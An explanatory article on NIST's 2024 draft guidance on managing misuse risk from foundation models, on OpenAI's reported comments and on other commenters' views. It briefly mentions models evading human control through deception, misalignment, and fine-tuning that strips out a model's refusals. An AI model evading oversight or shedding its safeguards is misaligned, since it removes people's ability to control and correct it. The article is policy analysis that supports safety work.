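# OpenAI's 2024 comments on the draft US guidance for managing AI misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1)

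## The July 2024 draft guidance

NIST AI 800-1 is a draft US government guideline on how companies that build large, general-purpose AI models can keep people from using them to cause deliberate harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on July 26 and took comments until September 9. OpenAI reportedly asked for flexibility in applying the guidance and for responsibility to be shared among all the firms that train, host, adapt and sell a model. The draft already let developers substitute their own methods if they could justify them, but it did not focus on most other parties.

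### The institute and its mandate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's measurement laboratory. It develops tests, standards and guidelines for fields from fingerprint matching to cybersecurity. It is a "non-regulatory agency", as Elham Tabassi put it in testimony to Congress, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, and so relies on partnerships with industry and on public feedback. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations of any size can adopt voluntarily. The misuse guidance builds on that framework.

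The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to find an AI system's flaws by attacking it). These were to include guidelines for assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of "dual-use foundation models". Two days later the administration announced AISI, a new body inside NIST that would develop standards for testing models and best practices for reducing their risks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

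AISI published its draft on the 270th day. The institute knew that the science behind it was young. Its strategic vision, released two months earlier, had listed problems including a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models and underdeveloped methods of testing them, according to NIST's summary, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

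NIST's release announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024), described the draft's contents as "voluntary best practices". Developers could ignore them without penalty, and no general AI statute required developers to follow them. As late as June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI.

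The guidance was voluntary, but its wording still mattered. The executive order also told Commerce to require companies developing these models to give the government reports that included the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". NIST could not require a company to run a particular test, but it could influence what a reported test was supposed to look like. Voluntary guidance can also become policy. In Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023), Tabassi said that NIST's guidelines "become the basis for good policymaking". Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, had already urged senators to make the Risk Management Framework compulsory for federal agencies.

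### Which models, which risks, which companies

AISI took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (training without human-made labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets this definition is covered by the guidance even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

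The draft's glossary defines misuse risk as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". This excludes accidents, bias, discrimination and the false statements known as hallucinations. AISI also left out smaller, specialised models, although it noted that people can misuse some image generators of that kind. The draft covered both harms that had yet to happen, such as a novel biological weapon, and harms already under way, such as sexual abuse imagery of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

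AISI addressed the practices mainly to "initial developers", the organisations that first build a foundation model. The glossary doesn't define the term, but the reason for focusing on these organisations is fairly clear, since they do the most to determine what a model can do, how others get access to it and what safeguards protect it. They are part of the AI value chain, which AISI mostly called the supply chain and which includes everyone who builds, hosts, adapts, deploys, tests or uses a model. A partner that shares control, such as a cloud company leading a model's deployment, also takes on wider responsibilities. Downstream developers and deployers, outside evaluators and auditors, civil society groups and government agencies also play important roles, AISI wrote, "but they are not the focus of this document". Much of the later argument about shared responsibility goes back to that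 statement.

### Four layers and a clause on alternatives

The guidance has seven objectives, which are outcomes to aspire to. Under each objective, AISI listed practices, which are suggested ways of achieving it; recommendations, which are details that often decide whether a practice works; and documentation, which the developer could show to the public or to selected recipients as evidence. For example, one practice under the objective of planning for misuse risk is to identify a level of risk that the organisation considers unacceptable. A recommendation under that practice is to define a separate threshold for each way someone might misuse the model, and the documentation is the thresholds themselves.

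AISI accepted that an individual practice "may not be appropriate for all contexts" and that other methods might reach the same objective. A developer that prefers its own method can document it in similar detail and add "a rationale for why the alternative practices match or exceed the efficacy" of AISI's. That condition is demanding because, by AISI's own account, there were hardly any methods for measuring the efficacy of safeguards.

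### Anticipating misuse and setting a limit

The developer begins, before the model exists, by drawing up a list of threat profiles (Practice 1.1). Each profile names the capabilities of concern, the people who might exploit them, and the malicious task they might accomplish. One might describe a novice with no laboratory training who uses a model to troubleshoot work on a dangerous pathogen. Another might describe a criminal group that uses the same model to automate network intrusions. AISI suggested that outside experts look for gaps in the list, perhaps by experimenting freely with a model. The developer documents the list, how it chose the profiles and who helped. AISI cited as reference points the policies on dangerous capabilities that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the start-up Magic already had, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

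Under Practice 1.2, the developer assesses what would follow if the misuse in each profile succeeded. It estimates how far the model would increase the scale, lower the cost or improve the effectiveness of the malicious activity, compared with other resources available to the same person, including other AI models and ordinary digital tools. It also estimates how often people might try, and considers defences unrelated to the model. If a laboratory supplier would refuse the novice's order, for example, good advice from a chatbot adds less danger than it otherwise would.

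This comparison reflects the idea of marginal risk, for which AISI drew on a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The paper defines the marginal risk of openly released models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. The term first appeared in the guidance in the second draft, AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The choice of baseline matters a good deal because a new model may add a lot to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what a rival's model already offers. AISI's wording in Practice 1.2 allows both comparisons.

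Under Practice 1.3, the developer next forecasts the planned model's dangerous capabilities by comparing its characteristics with those of similar models whose capabilities have already been measured. It then judges how uncertain the forecast is, given the differences between the models and the quality of the earlier tests. Where the forecast is uncertain and includes the possibility of significant risk, AISI suggested relying on it less and measuring capabilities at intervals during development. The documentation includes both the forecasts and measurements taken after development, so readers can check how accurate the forecasts were.

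Under Practice 2.1, the developer uses these estimates to set a threshold for each threat profile, the level of misuse risk it would consider unacceptable. It considers how much the model cuts the cost of the malicious task, how many more people could then carry it out, and at what scale or quality, along with the expected benefits and any legal duties. AISI supplied no figure or common scale, so two companies with identical models could set different limits and both follow the guidance. A company could also revise a limit as the expected benefits of its model grew. Under Practice 2.2, the developer turns the thresholds into a roadmap that sets out which security measures and safeguards it expects to have ready, by when, and what it will change if the risk outpaces them.

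### From theft to disclosure

Objective 3 concerns theft, because a thief with a copy of the model can remove or bypass most of its safeguards. AISI told developers to assess who might steal a model, including insiders, and to consider the probability of theft together with the model's forecast capabilities before development begins. If the resulting risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance, the developer should adjust or halt the work until its security improves. This advice assumes the model is a secret worth protecting, which is not the case for developers who publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), as the policy researcher Dean Ball objected in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1* (2024).

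Under Objective 4, developers measure misuse risk rather than forecast it. They can start with simple tests on easy tasks and move to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. For tasks too dangerous to test directly, such as making a weapon, they can use safe substitutes that require similar skills. Red teams then try to get past the safeguards. AISI wanted these teams to be external, independent and well resourced, with extra help where real attackers would have more time or expertise. Such a team must fail before a developer has good grounds for saying that a given attacker would probably fail too.

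Objective 5 covers how the developer should use those results when deciding on release. The developer considers what a malicious user could do with each form of access. Customers who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) may undo its refusals, and once the weights are public, the developer can do little to monitor use or withdraw access. Safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, and the developer should have evidence that they work before anyone relies on them. AISI listed examples of safeguards in an appendix, from filtering training data and blocking suspicious requests to not developing the model at all. The developer then decides whether to proceed with, modify, delay or cancel the release, preferably leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after release.

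Objective 6 covers misuse after deployment. Developers should monitor use while protecting privacy, plan their response to incidents, protect staff who raise concerns, promise not to sue outside researchers who test in good faith, and pay bounties for reported flaws. Under Objective 7, they should publish regular transparency reports, share details of their practices with independent parties who can hold them to account, and report verified cases of misuse to incident databases.

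These last two objectives involve the rest of the value chain, but only through the initial developer's actions. The developer asks the third parties that distribute its model to monitor their channels and share what they find, and it tells downstream companies what steps they should take. The draft contains no separate list of tasks for those companies.

### What AISI could not yet measure

Before setting out the objectives, AISI listed seven difficulties in identifying and measuring misuse risk, nearly all of which make a later practice less effective. Foundation models have so many uses that no list of threat profiles is sure to be complete. Larger models trained on more data usually perform better, but the link between size and any particular danger is uncertain, which makes the forecasts in Practice 1.3 less reliable. A model's skill at one task may be a poor guide to its skill at a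 related one, so substitute tests can be misleading.

Judging whether a capability will lead to harm is harder still. An attack may need equipment, materials and a means of distribution as well as knowledge, and the attacker may already have better tools than a foundation model. Developers often lack the specialists to judge such questions, particularly on chemical and biological weapons, where the relevant information may be closely guarded. Realistically imitating an attacker can itself be dangerous or unethical. Few techniques existed for testing whether safeguards work under real conditions.

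Evaluations can overstate or understate a model's risk. AISI noted that cheap benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm, but also that malicious actors may spend more time on a model than its evaluators do. The list therefore supports caution about both firm rules and the models themselves. Some commenters emphasized caution about firm rules. The software trade association SIIA, for example, asked AISI to label practices "aspirational" wherever it could not yet offer technical guidance.

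### The call for comments

AISI asked for help with some of these problems in a Federal Register notice of August 8, NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), which listed five optional questions. The first four concerned the practical obstacles to meeting the objectives, the differences between kinds of model and ways of releasing them, the role of real-world monitoring, and how to document practices usefully without exposing trade secrets. The fifth was how the guidance could "better enable collaboration among actors across the AI supply chain", including the roles of developers and their third-party partners. Commenters who wanted responsibility spread more widely were therefore answering one of AISI's own questions. AISI refused confidential submissions and promised to post all relevant comments that arrived by the deadline.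 More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society contributed, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

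## What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI reportedly asked for flexibility and for responsibility to be shared along the value chain. The text of its comments on the July 2024 draft was not available to confirm these requests, the reasons for them, or the practices OpenAI wanted AISI to change.

OpenAI explained its views to US agencies in other filings that year. It wrote to NIST in February and to another Commerce Department agency in March, both before the draft existed. In June it commented on a different NIST draft, a plan for international work on AI standards, according to a list NIST published. The February and March filings cover many of the same problems as the misuse guidance, but they can't substitute for the missing letter.

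### The February response to NIST

On February 2, 2024, OpenAI answered NIST's request for information about the agency's duties under the executive order. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) covered tests for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming, and ways of showing that an image or recording came from an AI system. It also described the company's Preparedness Framework, which tracked catastrophic risks in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and models acting autonomously.

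OpenAI also reported an experiment on whether its GPT-4 model gave people better access to information about creating biological threats. It recruited biology experts and students and randomly assigned half to a control group, which could use the internet and any other source except AI. The other half could use GPT-4 as well. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

OpenAI concluded that evaluators designing such tests should measure what a model adds to existing resources, work with outside specialists, and involve people who know how to get the best performance out of the model. AISI's draft later included a similar comparison with existing tools in Practice 1.2, though many others had also recommended one. OpenAI also warned that good studies with human subjects are expensive, and asked NIST to consider the cost when designing standards. Even a well-run study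 could be hard to interpret, because nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would significantly increase the danger of an attack.

OpenAI came fairly close to asking for shared responsibility on red-teaming. It said that it tests its models at particular times and under particular conditions, so companies that build products on them should do further red-teaming for the conditions they expect. It published its main findings partly so that those companies could build on them. OpenAI also called for collaboration across the "AI value chain", but this was about watermarks and the data attached to image files. Users would benefit from these signals only if social media platforms detected and displayed them, and at the time common platforms stripped out the attached data by default.

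### The March comment on open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is also part of the Commerce Department, had asked for views on models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI (2024) replied on March 27 and began by describing how it released its language model GPT-2. In 2019 it was unsure whether people would use the model for purposes such as writing phishing emails, so it released a series of versions and looked for misuse after each release. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

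OpenAI released the more capable GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, a connection that lets other companies build on a model while it stays on the developer's computers. The company said it did this mainly because selling access helped pay for its research and because an API let it respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access. As evidence that this worked, it cited an operation with Microsoft against state-linked hackers who had been using its models. OpenAI wrote that it could not have disrupted the hackers if they had been running the models on their own hardware.

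OpenAI said that under its Preparedness Framework, it rated each model's risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and would not deploy a model unless safeguards brought its risk down to medium or below. For models with open weights, it recommended testing the ways a malicious user might modify the model. It also argued that society should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, for example by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

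OpenAI thought developers should assess catastrophic risks in models costing "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" to create, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It opposed expecting the same for much cheaper models, because it considered them less dangerous and an assessment might take up a substantial part of the budget.

The comment ends with OpenAI's clearest known statement on flexibility from 2024. OpenAI wrote that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and that government policy should be "flexible and adaptable to future changes". It also praised AISI's voluntary approach. OpenAI was asking for policy that can change as the evidence does. It may also have wanted each developer to be free to choose its own tests and limits, but these statements don't show that.

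The two filings also show how freely developers can interpret a result. OpenAI described the biology experiment as inconclusive in February, but in March it told the NTIA that the study had found "no significant marginal risk" from GPT-4. An inconclusive result is weaker than that phrase suggests, because it is compatible with either a small real effect or none.

### The case for flexibility and the case against

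There is a strong case for revising the guidance as the science improves. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made this case in its own comments on the draft. It called the measurement of frontier AI safety "relatively immature", citing AISI's list of difficulties. If AISI had made a particular test the standard in 2024, developers might have kept running it long after it stopped being informative.

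The argument for letting each company choose its own methods also has some merit. A test that suits a chatbot on the developer's servers may miss the main dangers of a model whose weights are public. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, told AISI that red-teaming takes significant resources, which is harder on small firms, and that some threats don't justify the expense. If experts can't say how much extra information makes an attack significantly more likely, any numerical limit AISI imposed would be partly arbitrary.

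The danger is that a developer will choose a standard its model already meets. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined the risk levels, ran or commissioned the tests, and judged whether its safeguards had worked. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows that oversight was also internal. A safety advisory group made recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee could delay a release. OpenAI was by then revising the framework, including its risk thresholds. Companies should revise thresholds when they learn something, but they can also relax a threshold because it has become inconvenient, and outsiders may find it difficult to tell which has happened.

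Independent experts are a partial remedy. In comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, accepted that developers sometimes need their own specialists, for instance when a threat profile depends on information they can't safely share. But it wanted AISI to discourage developers from relying only on insiders, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome of a risk assessment. OpenAI had similarly written in February that having outside specialists grade a study helps assure others of its objectivity.

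Flexibility can also make companies hard to compare. BSA acknowledged that firms red-team in different ways, even when they use common techniques, and called for standardised practices. Later experience suggests that careful and careless companies may use their freedom very differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its use of external testers, but gave failing grades overall to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Guidance that left everything to the developer's judgment might have reduced safety only slightly at OpenAI but considerably at the other three.

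AISI's draft let developers choose their own testing methods and set their own risk limits. The freedom to choose methods is easier to defend, because developers know their models well and this helps them choose good tests. Knowing their models doesn't give them special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### The case for shared responsibility and the case against

Developers often can't see what people do with their models. In its objections to Practice 6.1, on monitoring for misuse, BSA compared four ways of distributing a model. A developer that offers its model through an API can see some of what passes through it, but may not understand the context. If another software company builds the model into its own product, the developer typically doesn't know who that company's customers are. Once a customer installs the model on its own machines, the developer can see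 nothing. With open weights, the developer may not even know who is using the model.

BSA concluded that deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use, may be better placed to monitor misuse and report incidents. They know what the system is for and what happens because of its answers. For example, a bank using a model to handle customers' messages may recognise an attempted fraud that the model's developer would mistake for ordinary correspondence. Downstream companies can also create risks by changing a model or connecting it to new tools. SIIA likewise asked AISI for guidance across the whole value chain.

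But companies further down the chain can't see everything either. BSA noted that contracts and privacy policies often prevent software providers from looking at their customers' data, and that even deployers may struggle to detect misuse. There may also be several firms between the developer and the deployer, who then have no direct way to communicate. If the guidance makes everyone responsible for monitoring without saying who must do what, each firm can reasonably assume that another is doing it.

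A more serious objection is that shared responsibility can weaken the duties of the company with the most control. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, divides current safeguards into five kinds. In practice, the company that trains the model filters dangerous material out of the training data. It also does most of the further training to make the model safer, although others can add to or undo that training. Responsibility for monitoring and access control depends on who hosts the model. The developer uses the fifth safeguard, evaluation before deployment, to decide whether and how to release the model. It makes this decision before any downstream company is involved, and a deployer can't make up for a dangerous capability it doesn't know about.

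A developer that sells its model through its own API has some control over all five. OpenAI offered its leading models this way in 2024, and it had told the NTIA that this let it find and stop state-linked hackers. The claim that developers can't see misuse is therefore weaker for OpenAI's own service than for open weights or models that customers install themselves. The claim still has some merit, since OpenAI may not know the customers of a company that builds on its API.

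A sensible division would assign duties according to what each party can see and change. The developer would test the model, protect it and warn customers about known weaknesses, while deployers would monitor their own uses and report problems to the developer. This would add duties for deployers without removing any from the developer. Agreement on the details has been slow. In November 2026, after a workshop on handling AI incidents with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify.

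### OpenAI's interest in the outcome

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both questions. It was an initial developer, so most of the draft's practices would have applied to it directly. Stricter guidance could have raised its testing costs and delayed its products, while giving more of the work to downstream companies could have reduced its burden. Axios, reporting on the February filings to NIST, wrote that the technology industry as a whole wanted rules that were not "too strict or prescriptive", and noted that the rules could ultimately affect profits. OpenAI's interest is a reason to examine its arguments closely, but they may still be right. Its proposals did not all favour it over competitors, since the exemption it suggested in March would have helped developers of cheaper models.

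The company was also working directly with AISI, which announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024, eleven days before comments on the draft closed. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their release, conduct joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. OpenAI said AISI and its British counterpart later tested the o1-preview and o1 models.

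The agreement allowed the institute to check some of OpenAI's work, which partly addresses the concern about companies assessing their own models. It also gave OpenAI regular contact with the body writing the guidance, separate from the public comments. NIST did not mention the draft when it announced the agreement.

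## How other commenters differed

Other commenters often made both of OpenAI's reported requests. Trade associations, university researchers and advocacy groups all told AISI that initial developers couldn't manage misuse alone, and many doubted that developers could yet carry out every practice in the draft. But some wanted AISI to respond by asking less of developers, while others wanted it to ask more, particularly of those building the most capable models.

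### Who should carry responsibility

TechNet, a network of technology executives, said in a press statement that the draft "falls short in clarifying" the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed to NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, which says that responsibilities differ with an organisation's role in a system's life cycle. The Chamber argued that AISI had given developers "unrealistic responsibilities" by concentrating on them. SIIA (2024) similarly contrasted the draft with NIST's guidance on generative AI, which covers the whole life cycle. It added that Objective 4, on measuring misuse risk, depends heavily on who uses a model and how.

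The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, explained the problem in most detail. A business that builds an application on someone else's model defines the task, chooses the model, gathers its own data, adapts the model, adds safeguards, assesses the risks and monitors the result. Each step can create or reduce risks. The risk also depends on the application's purpose. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options is much less risky than summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, though the technical task is the same.

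The Alliance proposed that AISI either cover everyone in the chain or confine the guidance to risks that initial developers are uniquely placed to reduce. Covering everyone would give deployers new tasks, while confining the guidance would give developers fewer tasks and leave no one responsible for the remaining risks until AISI wrote further guidance.

Some researchers outside industry also favoured wider guidance. In a letter published by Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, they supported the draft overall and encouraged AISI to write similar guidance for other actors, because developers are not best placed to reduce every type of risk. But their three main recommendations would all have added to developers' work, and they didn't ask AISI to relieve developers of anything.

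In joint comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, wanted developers to explain the limits of their tests and safeguards more fully to deployers. The two groups did not request separate guidance for deployers. A test of the underlying model may have little relevance to a particular product. For example, a model's tendency to agree with users might help someone use it for political manipulation, but hardly matters in an application that sets reminders. Deployers can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning a model on apparently harmless data may make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The two groups praised Meta and Google for publishing safety guides and tools with their open models, and asked AISI to add such help to its list of example safeguards.

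Five researchers at GovAI, writing in their own names, agreed with AISI that the focus should stay on developers (Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). They suggested that downstream companies consider the practices where appropriate. They also suggested that developers set up two-way channels with those companies for reporting misuse, and consider limiting how customers could modify a model. Their proposals went further up the supply chain than most, to the cloud companies that provide computing power. They suggested that developers could choose cloud companies that check the identity of customers training very large models, protect model weights from theft and keep records that investigators could use after an incident.

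OpenAI's reported request for shared responsibility resembles the trade associations' wording. In its February filing to NIST, OpenAI asked companies building on its models to do further red-teaming, but the filing doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted fewer duties for itself.

### How firm the guidance should be

SIIA wanted some practices labeled "aspirational" partly because it feared that voluntary guidance would become law. It noted that Colorado's new AI law already drew on NIST's work. If a regulator made AISI's practices compulsory, companies might have to do things that nobody yet knew how to do. SIIA therefore wanted technical guidance for every practice. The AI Alliance similarly asked AISI to recommend research into safety methods instead of expecting developers to apply methods that didn't exist.

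The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI co-founded, asked mainly for clarification. It wanted AISI to say whether the comparison in Practice 1.2 was a marginal-risk test, and to explain which outside experts were relevant. For biological threats, it suggested virologists, microbiologists and others with laboratory experience. It also asked AISI to distinguish models from the systems built around them, because a product may add filters or extra instructions that change how its model behaves. None of these requests would have removed a practice from the guidance. The Forum's letter is weak evidence of OpenAI's view, since the Forum said its comments reflected areas of consensus and didn't attribute any of them to a particular company.

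The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, started from much the same premise as SIIA but drew the opposite conclusion. MIRI (2024) thought the draft's language was too optimistic and asked AISI to state which practices were not yet feasible or reliable. It argued that if tests can't establish what a powerful model can do, it may be wrong to release the model widely.

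MIRI also objected to developers setting their own risk thresholds under Practice 2.1. Ideally, it wanted qualified outsiders to set or approve the thresholds, or at a minimum, independent experts and the public to be able to criticise them. It recommended numerical limits, such as a company promising not to deploy a model in any way that carried more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths.

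A limit like this is easy to compare with limits in other dangerous industries, but MIRI admitted that there was no good way to tell whether a model had crossed it. For the most severe risks, it therefore wanted developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and wanted independent assessors to check it. It also asked for "red lines", firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model reached certain capabilities in specified tests.

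SIIA and MIRI differed over who should bear the consequences of not knowing how dangerous a model is. Labelling a practice as aspirational accurately reflects the state of the science, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to do with a model whose dangers it can't measure. MIRI's approach does, but it would delay some models that are in fact harmless. That delay is easier to justify for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths than for one whose plausible misuse is writing spam.

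The GovAI researchers tried to address this by matching the demands to the model. They estimated that developers had already publicly released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters trained by self-supervision, and thought that few, if any, posed serious risks at the time. They wanted the most extensive practices to apply above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, the executive order's threshold for reporting to the government. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total roughly indicates a model's capability. Developers of models below the threshold could use fewer and less detailed threat profiles and skip the safety case.

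Schuett and colleagues wanted each developer to adopt a written safety framework and prepare a safety case before deployment. They also proposed basing release decisions on capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, which depend on the probability and severity of harm and which developers can't estimate reliably. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as how much it helps people in an experiment complete a dangerous task. The developer would test the model and proceed only if it lacked the worrying capability or had adequate safeguards. Risk thresholds would still help developers decide where to set the capability thresholds.

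This is more practical than MIRI's numerical limit because a developer can at least run the test. But someone must still judge how much capability is too much and whether the safeguards are adequate. The researchers acknowledged that there were no best practices for setting capability thresholds, and they asked AISI to soften its advice on setting risk thresholds for the same reason.

Other advocates of stronger guidance focused on accountability. EPIC (2024), a privacy research and advocacy centre, called for incentives and accountability mechanisms to make companies follow the practices. CDT and Data & Society asked developers to document how they set their thresholds, including how they weighed benefits and costs, because a company might exaggerate a model's benefits to justify releasing it. They noted that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not describe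 this weighing in detail. The Center for AI Policy was more satisfied in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It praised the thresholds, the protection for whistleblowers and the safe harbours for researchers, and asked AISI to clarify who should receive the documentation and when developers should carry out each practice.

OpenAI had asked for adaptable policy in its March filing, but it already did part of what the GovAI researchers wanted. The researchers named OpenAI among the developers using capability thresholds to make major decisions. MIRI demanded outside approval, which went well beyond OpenAI's internal oversight.

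### Whether the draft suits open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it, and can leave out any separate filter. The model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove it. If a serious danger emerges later, the developer can stop distributing the model but can't recall copies people already have.

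Several of AISI's example safeguards, such as limiting who can use a model or rolling it back, are unavailable after open release. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2024), from a technology policy think tank, called the deployment practices "flatly hostile to open-source models". SIIA thought open developers might be unable to meet Objective 5, which advises developers to widen access only when misuse risk is adequately managed. It feared people would take "managed" to mean eliminating any possibility of harm.

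Mozilla (2024), which makes the open-source Firefox browser, objected that AISI had assumed that models are centrally controlled. It said in its summary of the comments that most AI research and development involved models that people build together, distribute freely and run locally. Mozilla recommended describing "gradients of access" and the risks of each, from using a chat window to training a model, inspecting its weights and downloading it. This would help developers see what they give up at each step. For example, a company might let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, where it can still monitor use, without publishing the weights.

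Some of the criticism overstated the draft's demands. AISI's advice on monitoring and incidents did account for open-weight models. Where users can run a model independently, AISI suggested looking for other ways to detect patterns of malicious behaviour. Where a developer can't withdraw access, it suggested planning how misuse would affect the developer's future releases. Jung and the AI Alliance shared Dean Ball's objection to the advice on theft, but AISI had limited Objective 3 to cases where preventing theft is "necessary to manage misuse risk". The draft also let developers set their own risk tolerance rather than asking for zero risk.

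The critics' main argument was about marginal risk. Four days after AISI released its draft, the NTIA published a report on open-weight models that recommended comparing their additional risks and benefits with those of closed models and other technologies. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Jung and the AI Alliance wanted AISI to adopt the same approach. If a criminal can get equally good help from a closed model or a search engine, withholding another model's weights prevents little crime but deprives researchers and small companies of a model they could study, adapt and run without sending their data to someone else.

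Jung incorrectly claimed that AISI mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page. Under Practice 2.1, developers should weigh benefits against misuse risks when setting their thresholds, and the impact assessments that inform those thresholds compare the model with other tools. Jung had a stronger objection to the practices under Objective 5, which describe how open release reduces a developer's options but do not mention its benefits again. Jung proposed separate guidelines for open and closed models, or at least a clear statement of which practices applied to each.

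Schuett and colleagues gave the best reply. They accepted that open models have significant benefits but argued that these models need special care because users can remove the safeguards, nobody can reverse the release, and the developer can't exclude particular people, such as terrorists. They wanted developers to consider alternatives to open release, to assess highly capable models more extensively before publishing them, and to choose not to publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. MIRI likewise suggested offering powerful models through an API first, so that the developer could withdraw access if it had underestimated them.

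According to this reply, a developer's inability to monitor or recall an open model makes some practices useless after release, but it also makes testing before release more important. The marginal-risk argument is also weakest for the most capable models. It is a good argument for publishing a model that resembles several already available, but a model that surpasses them all may give criminals help they can't get elsewhere. Comparing each release only with what came before could also let danger build up through a series of small increases.

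The Stanford researchers asked AISI to affirm that its guidance should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". The GovAI researchers wanted developers to withhold the weights of a model that surpasses all others, even without such evidence. This difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, which, according to AISI, could happen often.

The AI Alliance accepted that developers of open models should identify the most significant misuse risks, red-team their models and fine-tune them for safety before release. It also accepted that they should give deployers guides and safety tools, collect reports of harmful outputs and reward people who find flaws. These measures would help honest deployers and might slow careless criminals, but they wouldn't stop a skilled attacker from removing a model's safeguards.

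In its March comment to the NTIA, OpenAI took a position on testing before release that was closer to the GovAI researchers' position than to that of the draft's critics. The comment doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted AISI to write separate guidance for open models.

### Risks and tests left out

AISI had excluded accidental harm from the draft. MIRI accepted this but asked for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. It warned that the categories overlap, since a malicious user might run a powerful model without proper precautions or use it to speed up unsafe AI development. The Center for AI Policy considered misalignment equally important and wanted AISI to cover it in this guidance or a companion document. The omission is notable because the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models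 that could help evade human control, and guidance on deliberate misuse is little help if a model does this without a malicious user.

CDT and Data & Society objected that the guidance excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination. They argued that people can deliberately use a model to promote hatred or spread falsehoods, and that these uses fit AISI's own definition of misuse. Bias can also affect the harms that AISI did cover. Fake intimate images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, while automated filters often remove ordinary images of LGBTQ+ people. A developer that ignored this bias might reduce one harm to a group while adding another. EPIC similarly argued for including bias, and also wanted AISI to address privacy throughout the guidance, since attackers can extract personal information from some models' training data.

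The Stanford researchers were more concerned with the quality of the tests. AISI had asked developers to describe their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce them, but hadn't said what that involved. The researchers wanted it to list the necessary details, including the prompts, the settings used to run the model and how the developer prepared the data. They cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompts shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Of 14 major developers in a May 2024 index, only three had evaluations of intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.

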